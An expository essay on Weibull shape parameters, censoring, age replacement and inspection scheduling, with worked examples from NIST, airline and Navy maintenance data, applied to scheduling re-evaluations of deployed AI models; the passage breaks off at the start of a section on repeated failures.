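# Weibull shape parameters and the scheduling of re-evaluation for deployed AI models

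## What does a Weibull shape parameter tell you about failures?

Engineers use the Weibull distribution, a formula with two adjustable parameters, to describe how long things last before they fail. The scale parameter, η (eta), stretches or shrinks the time axis. The shape parameter, β (beta), determines whether the risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises as a unit ages. Reliability engineers fit the formula to records of past failures in equipment such as bearings, pumps and disk drives, and infer a lot about the failures from the fitted β.

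An operator of AI models might hope to use this method too. Suppose a company tested several dozen models before deploying them, has a list of the dates on which some of them failed, and wants to know when to test the models again. The list resembles the records an engineer would start from, but it lacks information the calculation needs.

### From a list of dates to a hazard

The operator first has to turn dates into ages. A model that went live on 1 March and failed on 10 April failed at an age of 40 days. If a model went live on 1 January and was still working on 30 June, when the operator drew up the list, the operator knows only that it lasts more than 180 days. Statisticians call this a censored observation. A list of failure dates leaves out every censored observation, so the operator also needs a start date for each model that has never failed.

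Two functions describe ages at failure. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a unit is still working at age t. The hazard, h(t), is the rate of failure at age t among units still working at that age. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the hazard to a speedometer reading, a rate at one instant that may change at the next. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), which covers a storage company's disk drives, gives the example of a hazard of 0.02 per year, which means about 20 failures a year among 1,000 drives of the same age.

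The hazard at a given age is the failure rate among units that have survived to that age, so it can stay the same while the number of failures falls. If 10 of 100 units fail in the first month and 9 of the remaining 90 fail in the second, the risk is 10% in both months. Adding up the hazard from age zero to age t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), and the probability of surviving past age t is S(t) = exp[−H(t)].

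### The formula and its three cases

The Weibull distribution sets the cumulative hazard equal to (t/η)^β. Two formulas follow:

S(t) = exp[−(t/η)^β]

h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1)

When t equals η, survival is exp(−1), or 36.8%, whatever the value of β. So η is the age by which 63.2% of units have failed. Notation varies between authors. NIST mostly writes γ for the shape and α for the scale, and it warns that some software uses β for the scale, so the notation is worth checking before quoting a number.

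The exponent β−1 in the second formula does the work. When a unit's age grows fourfold, its hazard changes by a factor of 4^(β−1):

| β | Hazard when age grows fourfold | Units failed by half of η | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | halves | 51% | infant mortality |
| 1 | stays the same | 39% | random failure |
| 1.5 | doubles | 30% | wear-out |
| 3 | rises sixteenfold | 12% | wear-out |

With β below 1, the hazard is highest at the start and then falls. The textbook example is a batch with some defective units, which fail early and leave survivors that are mostly sound. With β equal to 1, the Weibull becomes the exponential distribution, which is memoryless, so a unit that has run for five years has the same chance of failing next month as one that started yesterday. With β above 1, the hazard rises over time, slowly for a β of 1.5 and steeply for a β of 3.

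NIST gives an example of the third kind, a fuel pump with a β of 1.5 and an η of 8,000 hours. A typical pump runs 800 hours a year, so after five years it has run for 4,000 hours, half of η, and about 30% of the pumps have failed.

The third column of the table shows that by half of η, a far smaller share of units has failed with a β of 3 than with a β of 0.5, even though a high β sounds worse. β gives the direction in which the hazard is moving but not its level, so an operator who wants to know how risky a model is today also needs η.

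A single Weibull hazard can only fall, stay constant or rise over time. Many products seem to go through all three phases in turn, and engineers call the resulting graph the bathtub curve. As NIST describes it, the failure rate starts high and drops for several weeks to a few months, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, then climbs as materials wear out. One can think of the curve as three Weibulls in sequence, with β below 1, then equal to 1, then above 1. A fitted β therefore describes only the period that the records cover. Six months of records on a fleet of new units may well give a β below 1, but this is no evidence about the failure rate in the third year.

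### How the fit is made

The standard way to estimate β and η is maximum likelihood. A computer tries pairs of values and, for each pair, calculates how probable the actual records would be by multiplying together one factor for each unit. For a unit that failed at a known age, the factor is the chance of surviving to that age multiplied by the hazard at that age. For a censored unit, it is the chance of surviving to the last age at which the unit was seen working. If a check found the unit broken but the exact time of failure is unknown, the factor is the chance of failing between the previous check and that one. The computer keeps the pair that gives the largest product.

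If β is fixed at 1, you can find the best estimate of the hazard without a search. It is the number of failures divided by the total running time of all units, including those that never failed.

Units that are still running when a test ends have a large effect on the estimate of β. In NIST's *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example*, twenty simulated units run for up to 500 hours. Ten fail, at ages between 54 and 386 hours, and ten survive. The fit gives a β of 1.72 and an η of 607 hours. (The simulation used a β of 1.5 and an η of 500.) Fitting the same formula to the ten failure times alone raises β to about 3.1 and lowers η to about 309 hours. When age quadruples, the hazard rises 2.7-fold under the first fit and about seventeenfold under the second. Without the survivors, every unit appears to fail before 400 hours, and the hazard must rise steeply for a whole population to fail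 within such a narrow range of ages. An operator who entered only failure ages into fitting software would make the same mistake.

A similar problem arises when records miss the start of a drive's life. Some of the Backblaze drives had already been running for some time when the records began. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* explains that such a drive provides no information about the hazard at earlier ages, and the calculation has to take its survival to the age when its records began as given. The same would apply to a company that started logging incidents a few months after its models went live.

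Before computers were common, engineers made the fit on paper, and many still draw the graph. Taking logarithms of the survival formula twice gives

ln[−ln S(t)] = β ln t − β ln η

which is the equation of a straight line with slope β. The engineer sorts the failures by age and estimates what fraction of all units had failed by each one. NIST's rule for the i-th failure among n units is (i − 0.3)/(n + 0.4), so the first failure out of twenty sits at 3.4%. Plotted on the transformed scales, the points should fall roughly on a line. Its slope is β, and the age at which it crosses the 63.2% level is η. For the same twenty simulated units, the line has a slope of 1.46 and puts η at 657 hours. Some versions of the plot fit the line the other way round, and then β is the reciprocal of the slope, as in NIST's *Weibull Plot*.

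So two respectable methods give β values of 1.46 and 1.72 for the same twenty units. Estimates from real data also vary with the method. In *Plotting on Weibull Paper*, Scholz (1996) took a published set of sixteen windings, seven of which had failed, and got 1.99, 2.06 or 2.38 depending on how he fitted the line. All three values are above 1, so they all indicate a failure rate that rises with age, though how far to trust a β from so few failures is a separate question.

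### What the fit describes, and what engineers infer from it

A fitted β describes how failures are spread over age. A β above 1 means that the hazard rises with age, but concluding that the units themselves are deteriorating requires further support. Engineers usually take β to indicate the kind of failure as well. Abernethy's *An Overview of Weibull Analysis* (2014) states the convention that a β below 1 indicates infant mortality, a β of 1 means random failures, and a β above 1 indicates wear-out. *Modeling Complex Life Systems* (2025) likewise calls a β above 1 "indicative of an aging system". These readings affect spending, since a workshop that believes its parts are wearing out will replace them on a schedule.

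The distribution's history is a good reason for care. Waloddi Weibull, a Swedish engineer, published his first paper on it in 1939, but it drew little attention until the 1950s, according to MathPages' *Weibull Analysis*. *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability* (Weibull, 1951), the paper that made it famous, begins with a chain that breaks when its weakest link breaks. Weibull derived the general form of the formula from that argument, but he chose a power of x for the exponent because it was the simplest function that met the requirements. He answered the objection that his distribution had no theoretical basis by saying it was "utterly hopeless" to expect one for things like the strength of materials.

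He then fitted the formula to seven sets of data. Only one of them, the number of stress cycles that steel specimens survived, was a set of lifetimes. The others included the strength of cotton fibres, the breadth of beans and the height of British men. For the diameters of fly-ash particles he found a shape parameter of 2.29, which describes the spread of particle sizes but does not mean that fly ash wears out.

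Later theory gave the formula more support than Weibull did. NIST points out that when a unit has many similar flaws, any one of which can break it, and fails when the first one does, the failure times should approximately follow a Weibull distribution. This happens in the insulating material of a capacitor, so the argument supports using the formula for capacitors. NIST also says the argument does not apply to a product in which one or two causes account for most failures.

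Four of Weibull's seven data sets did not fit a single curve, so he split each into two groups. A good fit after the split did not prove that the groups were real populations rather than a convenience. For the steel, he could check this against a second property. The fatigue data alone had suggested that 70% of the specimens belonged to one group, and when he looked at yield strength, 14 of 20 specimens, also 70%, fell into a weaker cluster. It seems the steel really was a mix of two kinds. He had no second measurement for the men and the beans, and he wrote that it was impossible to decide whether those groups were real.

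That seems the right standard for β too. The curve can suggest wear, but a separate examination of the units has to confirm it. Although Abernethy states his convention bluntly, he says elsewhere only that the slope "may provide a clue to the physics of the failure", and he advises engineers to examine the broken parts and sort the failures by cause before fitting anything. If they fit one curve to all of a diesel engine's failures, β will be close to 1, which hides both the early failures and the wear. *From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability* (2026), on faults in electric motors, uses a Weibull curve as a benchmark for the whole population of motors and a separate physical model to follow a fault as it grows in a particular motor.

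Even the finding that the hazard rises can depend more on the choice of distribution than on the data. NIST also fitted a lognormal distribution to its twenty simulated units, and it fit almost as well as the Weibull (154.39 against 154.27 on a standard score where lower is better). But a lognormal hazard rises and then falls, while a Weibull hazard with β above 1 keeps rising. Ten failures in 500 hours are not enough to show which distribution better describes the hazard at hour 5,000.

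An AI system's failure rate can also rise without the system deteriorating. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a model in which outside events, such as adversarial attacks or a shift in the incoming data, arrive at some rate, and each has some probability of causing a failure. Only that probability depends on the system. If attacks become more frequent, failures do too, and a Weibull fit could well give a β above 1 for a system that is as good as it was on the first day.

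### What "failure" and "age" could mean for an AI model

This arithmetic depends on three requirements that Abernethy quotes from the statistician D. R. Cox: an unambiguous starting point, an agreed scale for the passage of time, and an entirely clear meaning of failure. All three are easy to meet for a ball bearing, but none is easy for a language model, and I suspect this causes most of the difficulty in borrowing the method.

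Failure of a deployed AI model could mean one wrong answer, one harmful answer, an agent going beyond its assigned task, an incident serious enough to be reported, or a score below some threshold on a fixed test. A chatbot that gets 3% of its answers wrong will give its first wrong answer within minutes of release, so the time to that event doesn't help anyone plan a test for next quarter. A fall below a test threshold is closer to what a reliability engineer means by failure, because it can happen once, at a definite age, and leave the model unfit for its job.

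Measuring a model's age requires a starting point and a unit. The clock could start at the end of training, at public release, on the day a particular customer switched the model on, or at the last update. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) suggests that calendar time is often the wrong unit and proposes cycles of use for a whole system, number of calls for an algorithm, and miles driven for an autonomous vehicle. If two models have both been live for 100 days, but one answers 1,000 queries a day and the other 50,000, their ages in queries are 100,000 and 5 million.

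The choice of clock can change β. Scholz notes that raising a Weibull time to a power gives another Weibull time with a different shape. If a model's total number of queries grows with the square of the days since release, a β of 2 in calendar time becomes a β of 1 in queries, and apparent wear-out becomes a constant risk per query. With machinery, engineers usually know from the physics which clock to use. For example, they count load cycles for fatigue cracks because the cracks grow with those cycles. When engineers are unsure, Abernethy recommends trying several clocks and keeping the one that fits best. Language models have no comparable physics to guide the choice.

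The operator must also decide what counts as one unit. NIST reserves "hazard" for the first failures in a population of units that nobody repairs. A model that fails, is patched and fails again produces a series of failures, which calls for a different kind of analysis. Fifty customers running the same model may not count as fifty units either, because all the copies share the same flaws.

*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes applying survival analysis to deployed AI agents, using measures such as response delay and answer consistency to predict failure. Its survival curves are hypothetical, so they don't show how the hazard of real agents changes with age.

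If failure means scoring below a threshold, the operator can detect it only by running the test. If a model is tested in weeks 0 and 12 and its score drops below the threshold in week 3, the operator can record only that it failed between weeks 0 and 12. Maximum likelihood estimation can use such records, but they contain less information about when models fail if tests are less frequent, and the operator needs that information to schedule the tests.

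## When does a fitted shape justify acting at fixed intervals?

An engineer can use an estimate of β to decide at what age to replace a part that still works, and how often to check for failures that nobody has noticed. The case for scheduled replacement depends on evidence of wear-out, but scheduled checks can be worthwhile when the hazard is constant, and even when it is falling.

### Replacing a part before it fails

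Under an age-replacement policy, a workshop replaces each unit when it fails or when it reaches a set age T, whichever comes first. A planned replacement costs c_p. A failure costs c_f, which is usually higher because it includes lost production, damage to other parts or an emergency call-out. Replacing units earlier prevents more failures but wastes more of their working life.

Write F(T) for the probability that a unit fails before age T, which is 1 − S(T). A unit reaches its planned replacement with probability S(T) and fails first with probability F(T), so the average cost per unit is c_p S(T) + c_f F(T). The average time a unit spends in service is the area under the survival curve up to T. Dividing the cost by the time gives the cost rate:

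C(T) = [c_p S(T) + c_f F(T)] / ∫₀ᵀ S(x) dx

The cheapest T is where the derivative of this expression is zero. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, in *On optimality criteria for age replacement*, give the resulting condition:

h(T) ∫₀ᵀ S(x) dx − F(T) = c_p / (c_f − c_p)

The right-hand side is a positive number that depends only on the costs. The left-hand side is zero at T = 0 and has slope h′(T) ∫₀ᵀ S(x) dx, so it rises while the hazard rises and falls while the hazard falls. If β equals 1, the hazard is constant and the left-hand side stays at zero. If β is below 1, the left-hand side becomes negative. In both cases it never equals the right-hand side, however expensive failures are, and the cheapest policy is to run the unit until it fails. If β is above 1, the left-hand side rises without limit, so there is exactly one best replacement age whenever a failure costs more than a planned replacement.

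At constant hazard (β = 1), a new unit is just as likely to fail tomorrow as the old one it replaces, and with β below 1 it is more likely to, so planned replacement does not prevent failures. *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy* (Fox, 1965) states the two conditions for age replacement to make sense: a failure must cost more than a planned replacement, and the hazard must strictly increase. *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate* (1967) extends the negative result beyond the Weibull, proving that the best replacement age is never one at which the hazard is decreasing.

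Take a part with a β of 2 and an η of 12 months, for which a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement. The solution that Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen computed is 0.3365 times η, or about 4 months. Around 11% of units still fail before that age, but the cost per month is 46% lower than if the workshop waited for every unit to fail. Their solutions for other values of β, with the savings that follow from the cost rate, are:

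| β | Best replacement age (η = 12 months) | Saving over waiting for failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | none | none |
| 1.2 | 8.2 months | 6% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 months | 25% |
| 2 | 4.0 months | 46% |
| 3 | 4.6 months | 65% |

A best age exists when β is 1.2, but a few badly installed replacements would cancel the saving. The saving also depends on the cost ratio. If a failure cost only twice as much as a planned replacement, the best age for a β of 2 would be about 13 months and the saving about 3%. So scheduled replacement requires a β above 1, but that doesn't guarantee the schedule is worthwhile.

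Wisniewski (2019), in *Using Weibull Analysis to Guide Preventative Maintenance Strategy*, gives an example in which a breakdown costs $30,000 and planned maintenance costs $5,000. For a part with a β of 1.027, maintenance every 500 hours raises the total cost over 4,000 hours from $30,000 to $70,000. For a part with a β of 1.62, the same schedule cuts the total from $120,000 to $70,000, the lowest figure in his table. He rounds the expected number of breakdowns to a whole number; without rounding, the cheapest interval is nearer 800 hours. If the equipment will retire after 600 hours, planned maintenance doesn't save money on the second part either, because few units will break down by then.

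### How much equipment wears out?

Airlines used to overhaul most components at fixed ages. When United Airlines began to stretch those ages, its engineers plotted the hazard against age for many kinds of component to make sure reliability wasn't suffering. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report the airline prepared for the US Department of Defense, sorts the curves into six patterns. Only 4% of the items followed the bathtub curve. Another 2% had a clear wear-out zone at the end but no infant mortality, and 5% became steadily more likely to fail, with no identifiable age at which wear-out began. The other 89% had no wear-out zone, and after a certain age their hazard stayed roughly constant.

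Nowlan and Heap use "wearout" to mean only that the hazard rises with age, and they found it mostly in simple items such as tires, brake pads and compressor blades. A complex item can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its overall hazard rarely rises sharply at any one age. Overhauling a complex item can even make it more likely to fail, because the overhaul brings back the risk of early failures that the item had already survived.

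They also use an engine from the Boeing 737 to show that an age limit may bring little benefit even when the hazard rises. The engine's chance of failing within a 200-hour period rose from 7.5% just before 1,000 hours to 11.4% just before 2,000. Without an age limit, a million hours of operation would produce about 552 failures. An overhaul at 2,000 hours would reduce that to about 416, but the workshop would also have to overhaul 302 engines that were still running. On direct costs alone, the limit would save money only if an overhaul cost less than 45% as much as a repair.

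The US Navy later drew the same kind of curve for 52 types of submarine component, from valves to turbine generators. Tim Allen, an analyst at the Navy's submarine maintenance planning office, describes the results in Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*. After their early years, 71% of the types had a constant hazard. Another 12% had an identifiable wear-out age, and the remaining 17% had a hazard that rose steadily throughout. Allen compares the 71% with 89% from United Airlines, 92% from a 1973 study of aircraft and 77% from a 1982 study of Navy surface ships. In the 1982 study, 20% of items had an identifiable wear-out period, which he attributes partly to the corrosive marine environment.

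These percentages depend on the analyst's choice of cut-off. To count as rising steadily, a component's annual failure rate had to grow by more than 0.3 percentage points a year, and age had to explain at least a tenth of the variation. Allen points out that at 0.3 points a year, a failure rate of 10% a year would take 33 years to reach 20%. That cut-off seems sensible for planning overhauls, but a component classed as "constant" may still be deteriorating slowly.

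The curve also depends on which repairs analysts count as resetting a component's age to zero. Allen gives the example of a desurger, which contains a rubber bladder. Its failure rate rose gently when the analysts counted only planned overhauls, but when they included unplanned repairs and part replacements that had renewed it, the rate rose sharply at 133 months because of the bladder. Presumably many of the older desurgers in the first analysis had fairly new bladders. Sherwin (1999), in *A constructive critique of reliability-centered maintenance*, argues on similar grounds that engineers should collect and analyse data on parts, because maintenance acts on parts.

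Maintenance also flattens the measured curves. Mechanics who regularly replace seals and bearings prevent many of the failures that would have shown wear, and they leave each machine with parts of different ages. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), a guide for nuclear plants from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), concludes that complexity and preventive maintenance together remove the effect of age for all but a small proportion of components. The airline figures describe maintained equipment, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if the maintenance stopped.

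Other critics object to how people use the numbers. Reliamag's *Rethinking Maintenance* criticizes trainers for applying the 89%, which came from aircraft, to all industries, including those that use haul trucks or slurry pumps. Nowlan and Heap also counted types of item, so their figure does not show that 89% of failures have nothing to do with age, as the popular version claims. A few types that wear out could cause a large share of all failures. Ron Moore and Douglas Plucknette, two maintenance consultants writing for Reliabilityweb, add that the six charts have no time scales, so a period of "infant mortality" might last a day for an electronic instrument and a year for a transformer. They also dislike calling three of the curves "age-related" and the other three "random", since a high risk in early life is itself a relationship with age.

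Even with these objections, the data are fairly strong evidence against overhauling complex equipment at a set age by default. The Navy had been replacing the hydraulic cylinders in the torpedo tubes of Trident submarines every 160 months. Its records showed no relationship between failure and age for the cylinders that work the slide valves, and the records for the other cylinders looked similar. Periodic tests of pressure and cycle time could already detect deterioration before it affected performance. The Navy therefore dropped the scheduled replacement and relied on the tests, saving an estimated $2.3 million.

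### Checking for failures that nobody has noticed

A hospital's standby generator may fail in March without anyone knowing until the power goes out in June. Engineers call this a hidden failure. An inspection in April would cut the time without a backup from three months to one, though it couldn't prevent the failure.

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the best-known model of this problem in 1963. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) presents the model, in which only an inspection can reveal that a unit has failed. Inspections take no time, are always correct and do not harm the unit. The operator pays c_i for each inspection and c_d for each day that a failure goes undetected, and chooses the inspection dates that minimise the expected total cost.

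Suppose that the hazard is a constant λ per day and the operator inspects every τ days. Inspections then cost c_i/τ per day. Failures arrive at a rate of λ per day, and each stays hidden for about τ/2 days on average, since it is about as likely to begin early in an interval as late. Hidden failures therefore cost about λc_dτ/2 per day, and the total is

c_i/τ + λc_dτ/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

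τ = √(2c_i/(λc_d))

If an inspection costs $20,000, an undetected failure costs $5,000 a day and λ is 0.005 per day, then τ is √1,600, or 40 days. At that interval the operator spends $500 a day on inspections and loses an average of $500 a day to hidden failures.

This formula does not include β. At constant hazard, a unit that has just passed an inspection is as likely to fail over any given period as a new one, so the best interval until the next inspection is always the same. Scheduled inspections are useful because they find failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, whether or not the unit is ageing.

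The formula is an approximation that works when λτ, the expected number of failures in an interval, is small. In the example λτ is 0.2. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter that restates the 1963 model, gives the exact condition for periodic checks at constant hazard:

e^(λτ) − (1 + λτ) = λc_i/c_d

With the same numbers, the approximation gives 38.7 days. It comes from replacing e^(λτ) with the first three terms of its series. Both versions assume that the damage from a hidden failure grows in proportion to how long the failure lasts. If most of the damage comes on the first day, or if it accelerates, the best interval will be different.

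An error of a day or two in the interval hardly matters, because the total cost changes slowly around its lowest point. Inspecting every 20 days or every 80 days would cost about 25% more than inspecting every 40. A rough estimate of the failure rate λ is therefore enough to set a reasonable schedule. The interval depends on the square root of λ, so an operator who overestimates λ by a factor of four gets an interval that is too short by only a factor of two.

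But a cheap schedule may leave a system broken for unacceptably long. On average, a unit spends about λτ/2 of its time in an undetected failed state, where λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between inspections. EPRI derives this for standby equipment in power plants, and engineers who design emergency shutdown systems use the same rule. In EPRI's example, a standby motor with 0.05 failures a year is tested every three months, so the share is ½ × 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.6%, which is about 44 hours in a year of 7,000 operating hours. For the system inspected every 40 days, the share is 10%. Reducing it to 1% would require an inspection every 4 days, which would cost $5,000 a day.

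Testing more often reduces this share without reducing the number of failures. According to EPRI, safety analysts and maintenance staff often misunderstand each other on this point. The analysts see that a standby pump is more likely to work when needed, while the maintenance staff see as many broken pumps as before and conclude that the extra tests achieved nothing.

Nowlan and Heap advise engineers who don't know how a hidden failure depends on age to start by assuming a constant hazard and a pessimistic failure rate. In their example, the hazard is 0.5 per 1,000 hours and the proposed inspection interval is 500 hours. A unit that works at one inspection has a 78% chance of still working at the next, so its availability averages about 89% over the interval. If that is too low, the engineers shorten the interval. Some hidden functions, such as the fire-warning system of an aircraft engine,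 are so important that crews test them before every flight.

This approach works only if failures begin between inspections and last until someone finds them. EPRI discusses a rival model in which standby equipment fails only when someone tries to use it, with the same probability each time. In that model, frequent tests find no existing faults and only give the equipment more chances to fail. EPRI considers the model a poor description of most power-plant equipment, which deteriorates or breaks while idle, but accepts that starting damages some machines, such as diesel engines, whose cylinders lose their oil while the engine stands.

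### When the hazard changes with age

If β differs from 1, the interval between inspections should change as the unit ages. Keller, in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974), found a convenient way to calculate it. He supposed that checks are so frequent that a smooth function, the number of checks per unit of time at age t, can describe them. The expected cost at each age then depends only on the checking rate at that age, and the best interval is the earlier formula with the current hazard in place of λ:

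τ(t) = √(2c_i/(h(t)c_d))

A Weibull hazard is proportional to t^(β−1), so the interval varies as t^((1−β)/2). When a unit's age grows fourfold, the interval gets 41% longer with a β of 0.5, stays the same with a β of 1 and halves with a β of 2. With the costs from the 40-day example and an η of 200 days, Keller's method gives these inspection days:

| β | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
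|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 64 | 109 | 161 | 216 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
| 2 | 71 | 113 | 148 | 179 | 208 |

Each schedule fits five inspections into a little over 200 days. With infant mortality, the first inspections come sooner and later ones are further apart, while with wear-out the operator can wait longer at first but then has to inspect more and more often. These dates apply while the unit keeps passing, and the count restarts at zero if the operator replaces it with a new one.

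If β is really 2 but the operator ignores the shape and inspects every 40 days, the expected cost is only about 11% higher than with the schedule in the last row. For age replacement, the same change in β changes the recommendation from never replacing to replacing every few months.

Keller's smooth function is least accurate at the start, when checks are far apart. *Inspection Policies* compares it with the exact solution for a β of 2, an η of 500 and an inspection that costs as much as 10 units of undetected failure time. The first check comes at 178 under Keller's method and at 206 in the exact solution, but the tenth comes at 826 and 828. The effect on cost is small. Kaio and Osaki tried a refined version of Keller's method and two other shortcuts on a distribution with a rising hazard, and none cost more than 0.5% above the optimum. They recommend using whichever is handy. Keller's approach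 also has an advantage for an operator who sees infant mortality, because the 1963 algorithm requires a condition on the failure distribution that a Weibull with β below 1 doesn't meet, whereas Kaio and Osaki need no such condition.

Real inspections can also miss failures, so a unit that has passed may already be broken, and the operator can no longer treat it as good as new. Kaio and Osaki show that the best schedule at constant hazard then has a long first interval followed by shorter, equal ones. In one of their examples, where inspections miss 10% of failures and never raise a false alarm, the first interval is 15.1 time units and the later ones are 13.4. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that are both fallible and time-consuming, for any distribution of failure times.

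### Inspecting for a warning

An inspection can sometimes detect a problem before it causes a failure. A metal part may develop a visible crack long before it breaks, and an indicator pin can show that a brake lining is worn. Nowlan and Heap call such a sign a potential failure and an inspection for it an on-condition task, because mechanics remove the part only on the condition that it no longer meets a standard. Engineers also call this approach condition-based maintenance.

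The time from the first detectable sign to the failure determines how often to inspect. If a crack takes about 60 days to grow from visible to dangerous, inspections every 20 days will find it with at least 40 days to spare, while inspections every 90 days could miss its growth entirely. For this method, Nowlan and Heap require that inspectors can detect reduced resistance to a specific kind of failure, that a definite condition counts as a potential failure, and that the time between that condition and the failure is reasonably consistent.

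Regular inspections can help even when the warning doesn't appear at a predictable age. Water may leak into an electrical conduit in any year of its life and then take two or three years to ruin the insulation. EPRI uses this case to show how a process can start at random and still give a long warning. A replacement schedule based on age would do little for the conduit, but regular inspections could catch the damage. EPRI adds that many random failures give only a short warning, so the inspections have to be frequent, and therefore cheap and not disruptive to the equipment. Measuring a machine's vibration is a typical example. Condition-based inspection can't help if a failure gives no warning.

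The interval can also depend on what the last inspection found. Nowlan and Heap describe a set of vanes in a Boeing 747 engine that mechanics first inspect at 600 hours, measuring how far hot gas has burned through the metal. If the hole is no more than half an inch each way, they inspect again after another 600 hours. The interval drops to 200 or 75 hours for larger holes, and to 30 if the damage has spread close to the front edge of the vane. A β for the whole fleet would be a much cruder guide to when a particular engine needs its next inspection.

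### Which kind of task is a re-evaluation?

Re-evaluating a deployed AI model is an inspection. It can reveal that the model has dropped below an acceptable score, but it doesn't change the model. To justify testing on a regular schedule, an operator therefore doesn't need to show that models wear out. A constant hazard is enough if failures can go unnoticed in ordinary use, persist until a test finds them and do more damage the longer they last. A lasting loss of accuracy on some type of request would meet these conditions. Wrong answers that come and go by chance are closer to EPRI's failures on demand, and more frequent testing would do little to shorten them.

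Age replacement, which means replacing a model solely because it has reached a certain age, requires evidence both that the hazard rises with age and that the new model would start with a lower hazard.

Regular tests might also work as condition-based inspections, if scores decline gradually before they cross the threshold. The operator would then need to know how long such a decline usually takes, and would get no warning of sudden failures. Finding failures that have already happened is simpler, and a rough value of λ is enough to choose an interval for it. The operator needs β only to decide whether the interval should shorten or lengthen as the model ages, and estimating β requires more observed failures than estimating λ.

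## How many failures, and of what kind, does a shape estimate need?

Distinguishing a mildly rising hazard from a constant one takes dozens of failures. Most lists of AI incidents also record a different kind of failure from the one the Weibull formula describes.

### How precise is β?

The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate would typically fall from the true value if someone could repeat the whole study many times. Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Weibull distribution with reduced bias*, give the formulas for β. If all n units have failed, the standard error is about

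(√6/π) × β/√n ≈ 0.78β/√n

If observation stops when only r units have failed and most are still working, the formula for censored data gives a standard error for β of about β/√r. This approximation doesn't depend on the number of survivors, so the estimate is hardly more precise with eight failures among 4,000 units than with eight among 40. The calculation must still include the survivors, for the reasons given earlier.

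When few units have failed, almost all the evidence about β comes from when the failures occur during the observation period. Suppose an operator watches a large fleet for a year. Half of the failures should come in the first 6 months if β is 1, and in the first 7 months if β is 1.3. The operator would need many failures to detect that one-month difference.

A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. It extends about two standard errors either way, but β can't be negative and its error is proportional to its size, so it makes sense to multiply and divide by a factor instead of adding and subtracting. For an estimate of 1.3, the intervals are:

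| Failures | Every unit has failed | Most units still working |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 to 2.57 | 0.54 to 3.12 |
| 10 | 0.80 to 2.11 | 0.70 to 2.42 |
| 20 | 0.92 to 1.83 | 0.84 to 2.02 |
| 50 | 1.05 to 1.61 | 0.99 to 1.72 |
| 100 | 1.12 to 1.51 | 1.07 to 1.58 |

These are large-sample approximations, so they are rough with five failures. Even so, five failures are clearly compatible with any of marked infant mortality, constant risk or steep wear-out.

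For the interval around an estimated β of 1.3 to exclude 1, the operator needs about 34 failures if every unit has failed, or 44 if the interval extends equally far above and below the estimate. If most units are still working, the figures are 56 and 73. If the true β is 1.3, studies of these sizes would still miss the effect about half the time, because an estimate is about as likely to fall below the true value as above it. An 80% chance of detecting the effect takes about 70 failures if every unit has failed and about 115 if most are still working.

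A steeper rise can be detected with far fewer failures. By the same formulas, an estimate of 2 needs only five to eight. Missing a mild rise may not matter much, since age replacement saved only 6% in the earlier example with a β of 1.2.

Ten failures can be too few to show that a hazard is rising. In the NIST handbook's example of twenty simulated units, ten failures give a fitted β of 1.72, with a standard error of about 0.5 and an interval of 0.97 to 3.05. NIST also describes a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with β free and with β fixed at 1. For these units the test statistic is 2.8, below the 3.84 needed to reject a constant hazard at the 5% level. The simulation used a β of 1.5, so the hazard was rising, but the data weren't enough to show it.

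Five failures are much more useful if the operator only needs λ, the constant hazard in the inspection formula. The 95% interval for λ is wide, running from about a third of the estimate to 2.3 times the estimate. But if the true value lies in that range, a schedule based on the estimate costs at most 16% more than the best one.

### Small samples exaggerate wear-out

Maximum likelihood estimates of β also tend to be too high when failures are few. Makalic and Schmidt show that the average excess is about 1.38β/n with complete data on n failures. They simulated 100,000 samples of each size from a population with a constant hazard (β = 1). The average estimate was 1.17 with ten failures, 1.08 with twenty and 1.03 with fifty. An engineer who reads any β above 1 as wear-out will therefore often diagnose wear-out in equipment whose hazard is constant.

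One simple correction, which Makalic and Schmidt attribute to Ross, multiplies the estimate by (n − 2)/(n − 0.68). An estimate of 1.3 from ten failures becomes 1.12. The same estimate from five failures becomes 0.90, which suggests infant mortality instead of wear-out. Makalic and Schmidt's own correction subtracts the expected excess and extends to censored data. With ten failures and a true β of 1, it also reduced the mean squared error from 0.151 to 0.090.

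A bias correction changes the shape estimate but adds no information. Tevetoglu and Dazer (2022), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Enhance the Information on Suspensions*, report from their earlier work that a less biased β doesn't necessarily give more accurate confidence bounds, and that maximum likelihood does well with or without correction for samples larger than about 20.

They also trained a neural network on sensor readings to predict when unfailed engines would fail. They tested this on samples of 8 to 20 drawn from 100 simulated jet engines, with a quarter of each sample unfailed. Using the predictions made the bounds on early-life failures more likely to contain the true value in samples of 8, but not in samples of 16 or 20. The gain in samples of 8 came from poor predictions, which widened the bounds enough to include the true value.

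### First failures and repeated failures

All of these formulas assume that each failure time belongs to a different unit and that the units are independent draws from one population. Many failure records don't meet these assumptions. For example, a company that runs one server and fixes it each time it goes down has a long series of failures from a single repairable system.

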